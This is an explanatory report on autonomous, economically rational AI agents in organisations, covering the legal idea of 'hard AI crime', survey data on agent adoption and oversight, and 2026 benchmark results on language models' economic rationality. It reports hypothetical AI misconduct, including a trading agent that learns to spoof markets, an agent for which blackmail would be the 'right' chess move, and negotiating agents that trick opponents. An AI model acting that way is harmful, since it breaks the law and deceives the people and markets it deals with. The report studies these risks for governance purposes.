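# Autonomous economic AI agents in organisations and the legal tools for governing them

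## What is an economically rational AI agent, and why does it matter to the law?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Organisations have started to let such systems decide what to buy, what price to charge, when to trade, and where to put money and staff. Economists call a decision-maker rational if its preferences are consistent and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the action that best serves its goals on average across the possible outcomes. An AI agent that fits this description is economically rational. Such agents raise a particular legal concern because an agent that searches for the most profitable course of action may settle on an unlawful one that no human chose.

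### Agents and the people behind them

Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own produces text on request. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes what developers add to turn the model into an agent: a way of breaking a large task into smaller ones, a memory outside the model, and access to tools such as search engines, company data and payment systems. With these additions, the system can look up a supplier's prices, compare them with last year's and place an order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often set the goal in ordinary language, and the agent then works with much less human oversight or help. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for systems in which several agents coordinate, divide up a task and work on it over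 longer periods.

The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use in an organisation. One company can hold all three roles, as when a bank builds a trading agent and runs it on its own account. Often, different parties hold them. If a retailer rents a pricing agent from a software firm, the retailer is the deployer and the principal, and the software firm is the developer.

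The European Union's AI Act draws nearly the same line. The European Commission's online *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The division follows what each party can control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and request human input, and deployers to decide how much oversight a given action needs in their own setting.

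### Following a rule and pursuing a goal

Many automated systems make economic decisions without being agents in this sense. A scripted trading program follows a rule, such as "sell when the share price reaches €50", without representing what the sale is for. A goal-based agent receives a goal from its principal, such as maximising profit, and chooses among trades by predicting what each would earn. The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) point out in *'Hard AI Crime'* that both systems may place the same order. The difference is that the agent places it because it predicts that the order will achieve its goal.

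Principals have good reason to prefer goal-based agents. A rule fits one trading task, and if conditions change so that selling at €50 loses money, the script keeps selling until somebody rewrites it. A goal carries over to new tasks and markets. However, unlike someone who writes a rule, the person who sets a goal does not know what the program will do. The autonomy involved is still fairly modest. Nerantzi and Sartor require only that the agent select its own means to a goal that somebody else has set, not that it be able to choose or reconsider the goal.

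### Utility, expected utility and a pricing decision

Business goals often conflict with one another, and an agent that pursues several at once needs some way to trade them off. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number that shows how far it serves the agent's goals. Outcomes are also uncertain, so the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. That sum is the expected utility of the action:

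EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. For someone who values every dollar equally, its expected utility is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180, so that person should choose the lottery over a certain $170 but not over a certain $190. A firm with a $150 bill due tomorrow might prefer the certain $170, since the lottery would leave it short half the time. That choice would be just as rational, because the firm has a different utility function.

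Economic rationality requires consistent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions in 1944. The decision-maker must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Two further conditions, continuity and independence, govern how preferences extend to gambles. A decision-maker that meets all four conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if nobody has written that function down. A purchasing agent that prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity, and no utility function can represent its preferences because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

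The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that theorists disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or merely a convenient way to represent preferences. The second view is useful in practice for AI agents because a language-model agent typically receives its goal as a sentence, without a table of utilities, so an observer has to work out from its choices whether it is economically rational.

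Nerantzi and Sartor illustrate a utility function with a sales agent that has two goals, profit and market share. The agent predicts that raising the price would add €20,000 in profit but lose 15% of the market. Its utility function values each percentage point of market share at €2,000, so the lost share is worth 15 × €2,000 = €30,000. This is €10,000 more than the gain, so the agent should not raise the price.

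The decision depends on the €2,000 value given to each point of market share. At €1,000 a point, the lost share would be worth €15,000 and the agent should raise the price; the break-even value is about €1,333. The decision also depends on probability. If the agent saw an even chance of losing those customers and otherwise expected to lose none, the expected loss would fall from €30,000 to €15,000, and it should again raise the price. Customers who pay more, and any law that restricts pricing, affect the decision only if they change the agent's profit or market share, or if someone has put them into the utility function separately.

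### The machina economica

Nerantzi and Sartor call an AI agent of this type a *machina economica* and define it by four assumptions:

1. It can anticipate the possible outcomes of its actions and assess how far each one serves or sets back its goals.
2. It has a utility function that gives its actions values in a single unit, for instance money, according to how far they achieve those goals.
3. Its goals include maximising financial income and minimising financial losses.
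4. It acts so as to maximise its expected utility.

The assumption about income and losses makes the agent economic as well as rational. The agent can still have other goals, even altruistic ones such as limiting energy consumption. Nerantzi and Sartor reserve the superlative *machina economicissima* for an agent whose utility function counts only its user's interests.

Such an agent must be competent at reaching its goals, but it need not be conscious, aware of what it is doing, or moral. Nerantzi and Sartor borrow an example from a leading AI textbook, in which blackmailing an opponent would be the "right" move for an agent whose sole objective is to win at chess, provided the blackmail was likely to succeed and would not provoke others to react.

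*Homo economicus* is the perfectly rational person of economic theory. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) described AI research as an attempt to build "a synthetic homo economicus" and suggested that economists' theories about how to design rules might suit AI systems better than they suit people. People depart from expected utility theory in well-documented ways, and machines might do so less because their designers are aiming at rationality.

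It is unclear how far AI agents fall short of perfect rationality. No agent can find the best action every time in a complex setting, so *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) advises lawyers to understand "rational" as bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for decision-making that takes short cuts. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI agents are optimisers but warn that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers train a language model to predict the next word and then tune it towards answers that human evaluators prefer or that fit a set of written principles, and nobody can tell from this process what objective the finished system has.

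The worry about objectives seems the more serious of the two for anyone hoping to influence an agent through its costs. An agent that calculates roughly will still tend to avoid losing money, but a higher cost may make no difference to an agent whose goals do not really include money.

### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who delegates work faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not. A job applicant, for example, knows more about her own competence than the employer does, and once hired, she knows more about how well she has done the work. The agent also has discretion, because no instruction covers every case. Since the agent's aims differ at least slightly from the principal's, the agent will sometimes use that discretion in ways the principal would not want. The principal can watch more closely or write longer instructions,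 but doing so uses up time and money that delegation was meant to save.

AI agents raise the same difficulty. Kolt discusses a test devised by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent starts with $100,000 and must "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The agent must decide for itself which platform to use, which customers to target and how to market to them. Its owner can then quickly check the bank balance, but it takes some effort to find out how the agent made the money.

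Human agents who betray their principals mostly do so for their own benefit, but Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. Their aims more often diverge from their principals' because somebody specified the goal incompletely. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the contracts that economists study, which cannot provide for every contingency either. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the usual result: people leave something they care about out of the objective, and the system finds an optimal solution that pushes the missing thing to an extreme. For example, an agent running an online business might turn a profit, which is easy to measure, through dubious practices, which are much harder to measure.

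### Why the law takes an interest

A principal may leave the law out of its instructions to an agent. A human manager told to raise profits would normally assume that fraud is forbidden, but the self-interested agent that Nerantzi and Sartor describe observes only the constraints that someone has designed into it.

Their running example is an AI trader that learns to spoof, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before execution. This misleads other traders about supply and demand. The agent's goal of making a profit is lawful, but by learning from the results of its earlier trades, it could discover that spoofing increases its profits.

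People used computers to manipulate markets before agents of this kind existed. According to Nerantzi and Sartor, spoofing by one man, Navinder Sarao, set off losses of about one trillion US dollars in 20 minutes during the flash crash of 2010. Sarao had chosen the strategy himself, and the authorities traced it to him through the digital trail his algorithm left. If a goal-based agent had chosen the strategy instead, the trail might still lead to a person, but one who had asked only for profit.

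This matters because many economic crimes depend on intention. Placing an order and later cancelling it is legal, for example, unless the trader meant to cancel from the start. If an AI agent manipulates a market and none of its programmers, vendors or users intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, there may be nobody to convict under criminal law. Nerantzi and Sartor call this "hard AI crime". The argument is hypothetical and assumes that the agent is capable enough to find the unlawful strategy and that the strategy is profitable even after allowing for the risk of getting caught. But economic rationality may also give the law a way to influence such an agent, since an agent that counts its losses might respond to a penalty.

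In their May 2024 article, Nerantzi and Sartor described *machinae economicae* as "still rare and very much in development", mostly found in laboratories and universities, and conceded that their proposals had only limited application for the time being. They had no doubt that the model would "become mainstream in many domains" as people entrusted AI agents with more and more important tasks. They also expected that preventing crimes by these agents would soon be an urgent policy concern, though they gave no date.

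The statement is a little hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, which describes the most advanced trading algorithms of the day as already pursuing financial goals by means they choose themselves. Presumably a trading system can be goal-based and still not meet the four assumptions. The forecast has the same gap, because organisations could delegate many purchasing and pricing decisions to agents with inconsistent preferences, or to agents that do not really have money as a goal, without the *machina economica* becoming any more common than it was in 2024.

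## Which decisions have organisations handed to AI agents, and with how much independence?

By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI in some part of their work. Far fewer let AI agents make decisions, and the agents in use mostly wrote software. Some companies let agents spend money or agree terms with suppliers. Most public information about these agents comes from the companies that sell or run them, which makes it hard to tell how independent the agents are or how well they perform.

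### AI use in official statistics

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting the answers by employment raises the figure to 32%, since large firms use AI more. Among the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Two-thirds of these firms used it only to help workers with their tasks.

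The share has since risen by about seven points, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the Bureau's series as reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Four weeks later it was 25.0%, but by then the Bureau had changed the question. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the former name was AI. The first result under the new wording was 24.2%, so the change does not seem to have confused many respondents. An earlier change had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so the lower figures from that period are not comparable with the current ones.

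Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 21% to 24% for firms with fewer than 50. Rates differ about as much between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

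Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Bureau's 18% with a November 2025 survey of senior leaders, which implies that 78% of the American labour force works at a firm that uses AI. Allen attributes the difference mainly to sampling and weighting. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, so they count for far more in an employment-weighted figure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bureau's own employment-weighted figure for about the same months was 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Allen also suggests that the Bureau's respondents may report only substantial uses of AI, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use it. These two factors probably matter more than Allen supposes.

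Many firms use AI, but their use tends to be shallow. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, but only 10% of those used it extensively. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a European Central Bank study in which about 70% of euro-area firms used AI and 7% called their use significant. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that 61% of service firms around New York used AI in their business processes, but in the median adopting firm only 17% of workers did. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

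### From AI use to agent use

Most of these surveys can count a firm as an AI user if its staff draft emails with a chatbot, so they give little idea of how many firms use agents. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), measures agent use separately. Interviewers spoke to 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and found that 16% used AI. Of those, 7% used agentic AI, or about one in ninety of all businesses. Among the AI users, 84% said a person checked the AI's outputs or decisions or had at least some input into them, and 2% said nobody did.

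These interviews are old for such a fast-moving technology. More recent official surveys cover AI agents, but group them with other tools. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, report that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in 2026. A quarter of these used tools in a category that combines coding tools and AI agents. That is about 17% of all the firms, which is best read as an upper limit on agent use in that survey. Statistics Canada asks about "decision making systems based on AI". Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using businesses that had such systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7%, while the share of all businesses using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2%. Multiplying these shares gives an increase from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all Canadian businesses. However, this category could also include systems that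 are not agents, such as a credit-scoring program that has no goal and does not plan.

Consultancies and trade publications ask about agents directly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. It defines agents as systems built on foundation models (such as the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged from a year earlier, and another 41% said their organisation had no agents.

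McKinsey's "scaling" phase comes after experimenting and piloting. It describes how far an organisation has rolled out its agents, and a rollout in one department counts. The term doesn't cover what the agents may do without permission. For example, an insurer could be scaling an agent that prepares every claim for a human to approve.

The shares are much lower than 40% in any single function. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. In the other eight functions, which include marketing and sales, supply chains and corporate finance, the figure was between 3% and 9%. Retailers and makers of consumer goods used agents most in marketing and sales, while advanced manufacturers used them most in supply chains and production. Agents are therefore still less common in most of the functions where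 they might commit large sums.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents are probably keener on AI than most people. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, more than double the Census Bureau's rate for firms with 250 or more employees. Almost three-quarters of those who described their own use of AI at work were senior managers or above, the group that Allen suspects of over-reporting. The 13-point rise among large organisations is more informative than the level. With 595 respondents from such organisations, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise, but a change in who chose to answer might.

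Trade-press figures need even more caution. According to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*, 25% of services companies were using or piloting agents in November 2025, up from 4.3% in August. Such a large rise in three months seems more likely to come from small trials, a small sample or looser use of the term "agent" than from working deployments at a fifth of these companies.

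Few surveys measure how much an agent may do by itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) is an exception, based on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams, whose agents handled work including insurance claims, customer care and human resources. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises the results: 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on humans to evaluate their work. Practitioners deliberately kept autonomy low because they could not yet make the agents reliable enough. Models have improved a good deal since, so the ten-step figure may already be out of date, but reliability would matter even more for an agent that spends money.

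### How long agents work unattended

The most detailed evidence on agents' independence comes from records of what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's Claude models up to early 2026. It covered sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which researchers could follow from start to finish. It also covered a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message, and the researchers could not link one call in this sample to the next.

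In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted at least 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly twice as long as in early October 2025. The figure then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and the new users had different habits.

Anthropic argues that users could safely grant more autonomy than they do. It notes that the long stretches grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is loose. METR's figure is the time a human would need for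 the task, and a fast agent might finish it in 20 minutes. A 50% success rate would also be a poor reason to give an agent unsupervised control of a company's bank account.

Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but their approval habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

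That seems plausible, and it may be a sensible way to supervise software work, since a programmer who interrupts late can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It would suit purchasing or trading less well, because a manager who interrupts after the agent has accepted a supplier's offer may have a contract to honour.

The tool calls from other companies' agents covered a wider range of work, though software engineering accounted for almost half of them. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, presumably because people don't want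 to approve hundreds of small steps.

These figures have serious limitations. They cover only one company's models, and Claude classified the actions. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards, so the true level of oversight may be higher. The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so a programming agent that edits a file 200 times counts as much as 200 agents that each place one order. Agents with economic tasks could therefore make up a larger share of deployments than of tool calls.

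Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. Coding agents were clearly doing more work, but hours of use don't measure how much of that work people checked.

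### Buying software

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs an online marketplace where companies buy software from many vendors. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AWS introduced tools that let a customer authorise an agent to make certain purchases without waiting for a person. For example, a product manager might ask an agent to build a company website with a login page, which many companies rent from a specialist vendor. The agent can compare vendors, pick one, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month so that it can build a working prototype.

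Each customer sets its own limits for the agent. It can give the agent a budget for particular products and write rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the marketplace, said that a company could require human approval for every purchase or let agents buy a whole category of products "100% independently". An executive at Vanta, a compliance firm that works with AWS on the new tools, expected agents to take over small, frequent purchases and people to stay involved in deals worth seven figures or more.

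A purchase also has to pass checks other than approval to spend. The buyer's IT department, for example, may want to know how the vendor handles company data. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest delay after choosing a vendor. An agent can do much of this work too, comparing a vendor's documents with 50 or 60 requirements and quoting the passage that supports each conclusion so that a human reviewer can check it. The head of Drata, which sells such a service, said this takes minutes, whereas the manual process took weeks.

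All of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell, and Shao wrote as the tools were being introduced. Faster purchasing is plausible, but some months of customers' records would be needed to show whether the agents choose suitable software at a fair price and how often people have to cancel the agents' purchases.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Large companies have thousands of suppliers and too few buyers to bargain with all of them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to agree binding terms in more supplier deals than a human team could handle.

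A negotiating agent has more discretion than an agent that picks from a price list, because it decides what to offer and what to concede. How much more depends on the limits the company sets. If Walmart lets its agent settle anywhere between a 1% and a 3% discount, the agent has little discretion. It has much more if it may trade a lower price for a longer contract and faster payment, which are commercial judgements that used to need a buyer. Binding terms do not prove that the agent acted independently, because a manager might sign every contract before it takes effect. Outsiders cannot tell how much independence these agents have without the companies' own rules and results.

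PYMNTS also describes a large experimental competition between negotiating agents in which one did well by tricking its opponents into revealing their private positions. If a company writes its highest acceptable price into its agent's instructions, an opponent could trick the agent into revealing it. Having separate software reject any deal above that price would be safer, although an agent that does not know the limit may waste time negotiating deals that the software will reject.

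### Supply chains

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) opens with an apparently hypothetical ship in the Red Sea that detects a security risk, reroutes itself around the Cape of Good Hope, reallocates stock and renegotiates delivery dates with customers, all within minutes and without human involvement. This would be a very large delegation, because a longer voyage takes more fuel and time, and each renegotiated delivery could mean a discount or a penalty. The article's main figure is a projection that 45% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will have agents coordinating their supply chains by 2029.

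Tinkoff and colleagues report that respondents to the McKinsey survey named supply chain management among the functions where AI most often cut costs. The question covered AI of every kind, including forecasting programs that companies used long before language models, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates. They support the view that AI saves money in supply chains, but provide almost no evidence on whether organisations should let it reroute a ship.

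### Pricing

Pricing software decides only the price of a product at a given moment, and it may change prices too often for a person to approve each change. The Census Bureau's new question includes pricing among its examples of AI use but does not count it separately.

Some of the best independent evidence is about software that predates today's agents, used no language model and could only change prices. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The software therefore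 seems to have earned its owners more money at drivers' expense.

### Trading and data centres

Automated trading also long predates language models. Most trading programs follow rules or optimise a narrow strategy, and a firm can cap how much they buy or lose. Language-model agents have begun to appear alongside them. When Anthropic grouped agents' tool calls by type, one cluster came from agents that "autonomously execute cryptocurrency trades for profit generation". The cluster averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest of any group, and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The low risk score would make sense if many were simulations or involved small sums. But Claude scored each action separately, so the score would not reflect losses that built up over many trades.

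A company may give an AI system direct control of a task when the task is narrow enough. In 2018 Google did this with a machine-learning system that managed the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best combination within safety limits. A second layer of software checked each instruction, and operators could take back control at any time. By Google's own figures, the system cut energy use by about 30% on average. Google pays the electricity bill, so it had little reason to overestimate the savings.

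### Which deployments come close to a *machina economica*?

The older optimising systems have much in common with Nerantzi and Sartor's economically rational, money-seeking agent. Google's cooling system predicts and compares outcomes, but it does so to save energy and does not represent money. Pricing software is more like their agent because it seeks profit. Both systems choose from a very short list of possible actions, so neither could find a fraud that its owner had not thought of, although pricing software can do harm just by setting prices.

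Language-model agents have the opposite profile. The AWS purchasing agent can search the market, read contracts, check a vendor's security and pay, which gives it many more ways to go wrong. But its budget is mostly just a limit on what it can spend. An agent with $500 and an instruction to get a login page working has no reason to prefer a $100 service to a $400 one, unless someone has also told it to economise. An agent that negotiates with suppliers is a better candidate because its job is to get a good price. Its owner may not know whether it weighs each concession by its expected value or just imitates the way skilled negotiators talk.

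The cryptocurrency agents, if they are trading with real money, come closest to the *machina economica*. They have an explicit profit goal, a high degree of independence and a language model's range of possible actions. But they appear to be a tiny part of what agents do. Nerantzi and Sartor described the *machina economica* as rare, and that still looks about right at the end of 2026, even though delegation to agents in general has grown quickly since they wrote.

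## How close do AI agents come to economic rationality in tests?

The strongest language models of 2026 make nearly perfect choices in small problems with stated rules, odds and goals. They do worse when they have to work out an opponent's strategy themselves, and a change of wording can alter their choices. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions or playing games for imaginary money, so it is stronger evidence about the model inside an agent than about an agent at work in a company.

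Researchers test four abilities. Consistency tests check whether a model's choices could all come from one set of preferences. Risk tests have the model choose between a certain sum and a gamble. Tests of profit maximisation resemble an economics exam, and strategy tests put the model in games where the result depends on what other players do. Consistency is the most basic ability, because no utility function can describe an agent whose choices contradict each other.

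### Reading preferences from choices

Economists infer preferences from purchases. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it has revealed that it likes the first at least as much as the second.

Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of 10 to spend on paper and ink. On Monday paper costs 1 and ink costs 2, and the agent buys 2 units of paper and 4 of ink, for 2 + 8 = 10. It could have bought 4 units of paper and 2 of ink for only 8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the agent buys 4 units of paper and 2 of ink, again for 10. Monday's bundle would now have cost 8. Each day the agent rejects a cheaper bundle that it buys on the other day, so its choices contradict each other.

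The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of choices. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it prefers bundle X to bundle Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the agent bought Y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices fits some utility function if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

Afriat also devised an efficiency score, described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The researcher shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 8 each time, so it stops being a cheaper alternative once the budget falls from 10 to 8. The score is therefore 0.8, which means the agent behaved roughly as if it were wasting a fifth of its money. A score of 1 normally indicates full consistency, but an agent can also score 1 despite a contradiction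 if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

People often fail the strict test. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 budget choices, and only 20 (13%) passed. Fifty choices contain 1,225 pairs, and one contradictory pair is enough to fail, so the efficiency score is usually more informative than the pass rate.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this score and three others to GPT's choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Hadfield and Koh count it among the studies in which language models behaved like textbook expected-utility maximisers. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model, version and subject. The theory also assumes a single decision-maker, but a language model can play a cautious pensioner in one conversation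 and a gambler in the next. *Revealed Rationality* suggests giving the model a fixed role and testing for consistency within it. That would suit a company, whose agent normally has one role, but a good score would then apply only to that role.

### Exams in economics

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 "elements", such as computing an expected value or ignoring money already spent. The elements fall into four settings: basic mathematics and logic, decisions by a single agent, decisions that involve other agents, and decisions on behalf of a group. Questions range in difficulty from grade 1 to grade 13. A map of dependencies shows which elements build on which, so a researcher can trace a failure on a hard question back to a simpler one.

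The researchers generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of the elements and tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo, which did best, was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, but from grade 9, where it had to find the best reply to an opponent's move, it did no better than guessing. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing.

For simplicity, STEER treats risk neutrality as the correct attitude to money, without claiming that this is right in every case. A cautious model can therefore lose marks for rational choices.

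A sequel, Raman, Lundy and colleagues' *STEER-ME* (2025), covered 58 elements of supply and demand and tested 27 models. Profit maximisation was among the hardest elements. Almost every model scored close to chance on it, except OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

The other models often used the answer options to avoid solving the problem directly. For a question about how much a maker of leather wallets should invest before the next day's market, GPT-4o calculated the profit from each of the four options and picked the one with the largest. When the researchers hid the options until the model had finished reasoning, its accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, about two points above guessing. When models had to write their own answer, none scored above 10%, though o1-preview was not tested this way.

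Trying every option is sensible when a manager has four quotes to compare, but it helps less in setting a price, where nobody supplies the options. The models also tended to solve a more familiar problem than the one they were given. In about half of its wrong answers to one type of question, GPT-4o maximised a consumer's utility within a budget instead of finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility. A company might not notice such a mistake, because the working looks competent.

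These results are now outdated. The success of o1-preview suggested that most of the difficulty lay in working through the calculation, and models have since become far better at that.

### Consistency and risk in 2026

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether choices by several model families were consistent with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered immediately. They also tended to choose the option with the higher expected value, even when nobody had told them to.

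The most detailed results concern Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When choosing between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became larger than the guaranteed sum. It weighted probabilities close to their stated values and showed little of the loss aversion found in people.

But the model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a similar bet with unknown odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Under expected utility theory, the preference is justified only if the agent expects the unknown odds to be worse. Business decisions seldom come with stated odds, so this exception may matter more in practice than the results on gambles with known odds.

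*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied 12 models that answered without reasoning. Each model saw the expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of investment portfolios and chose between them by giving a single letter. Every model rejected portfolios with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation. On a scale where 1 means perfectly transitive rankings, the models scored between 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) and 1.

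Buchanan and Foster's results are more favourable than those of Tak and colleagues, who found that models without reasoning often failed basic conditions of rationality. The difference may come partly from method. Many models favour an option because of its position in a list, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before scoring most of the tests. Averaging helps separate a model's preferences from the effect of position, but an agent at work usually sees a list of suppliers in only one order, so position can still affect its choice.

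The models did worst when the options included a plainly inferior third portfolio. It should not have affected the choice between the other two, but it changed every model's odds of picking one over the other. On an index where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1. The inferior option usually changed the strength of a model's preference without reversing it, so it would tip only close decisions. A seller could still exploit this by listing a poor product next to two evenly matched ones.

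All 12 models were averse to risk, but the most risk-averse was nearly four times as averse as the least. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 35%, and one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Based on Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Qwen3-8B would choose the first and Ministral 3 the second. A company that switched from one model to the other would change its investment policy, perhaps without realising it. Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can set a model's risk aversion, by fine-tuning an open model to match preset levels very closely.

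The 2026 studies differ on how models treat risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models often treat the amount of a good as its utility, which is a sign of risk neutrality, although it did not try to establish that they had coherent utilities. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a much larger set of games and found that 20 of 25 models took very few risks. The studies used different tasks and models, and models may have no general attitude to risk.

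### Games against an opponent

Well-known games make poor tests because their solutions are probably in a model's training data. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program to generate new betting games with hidden cards. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games.

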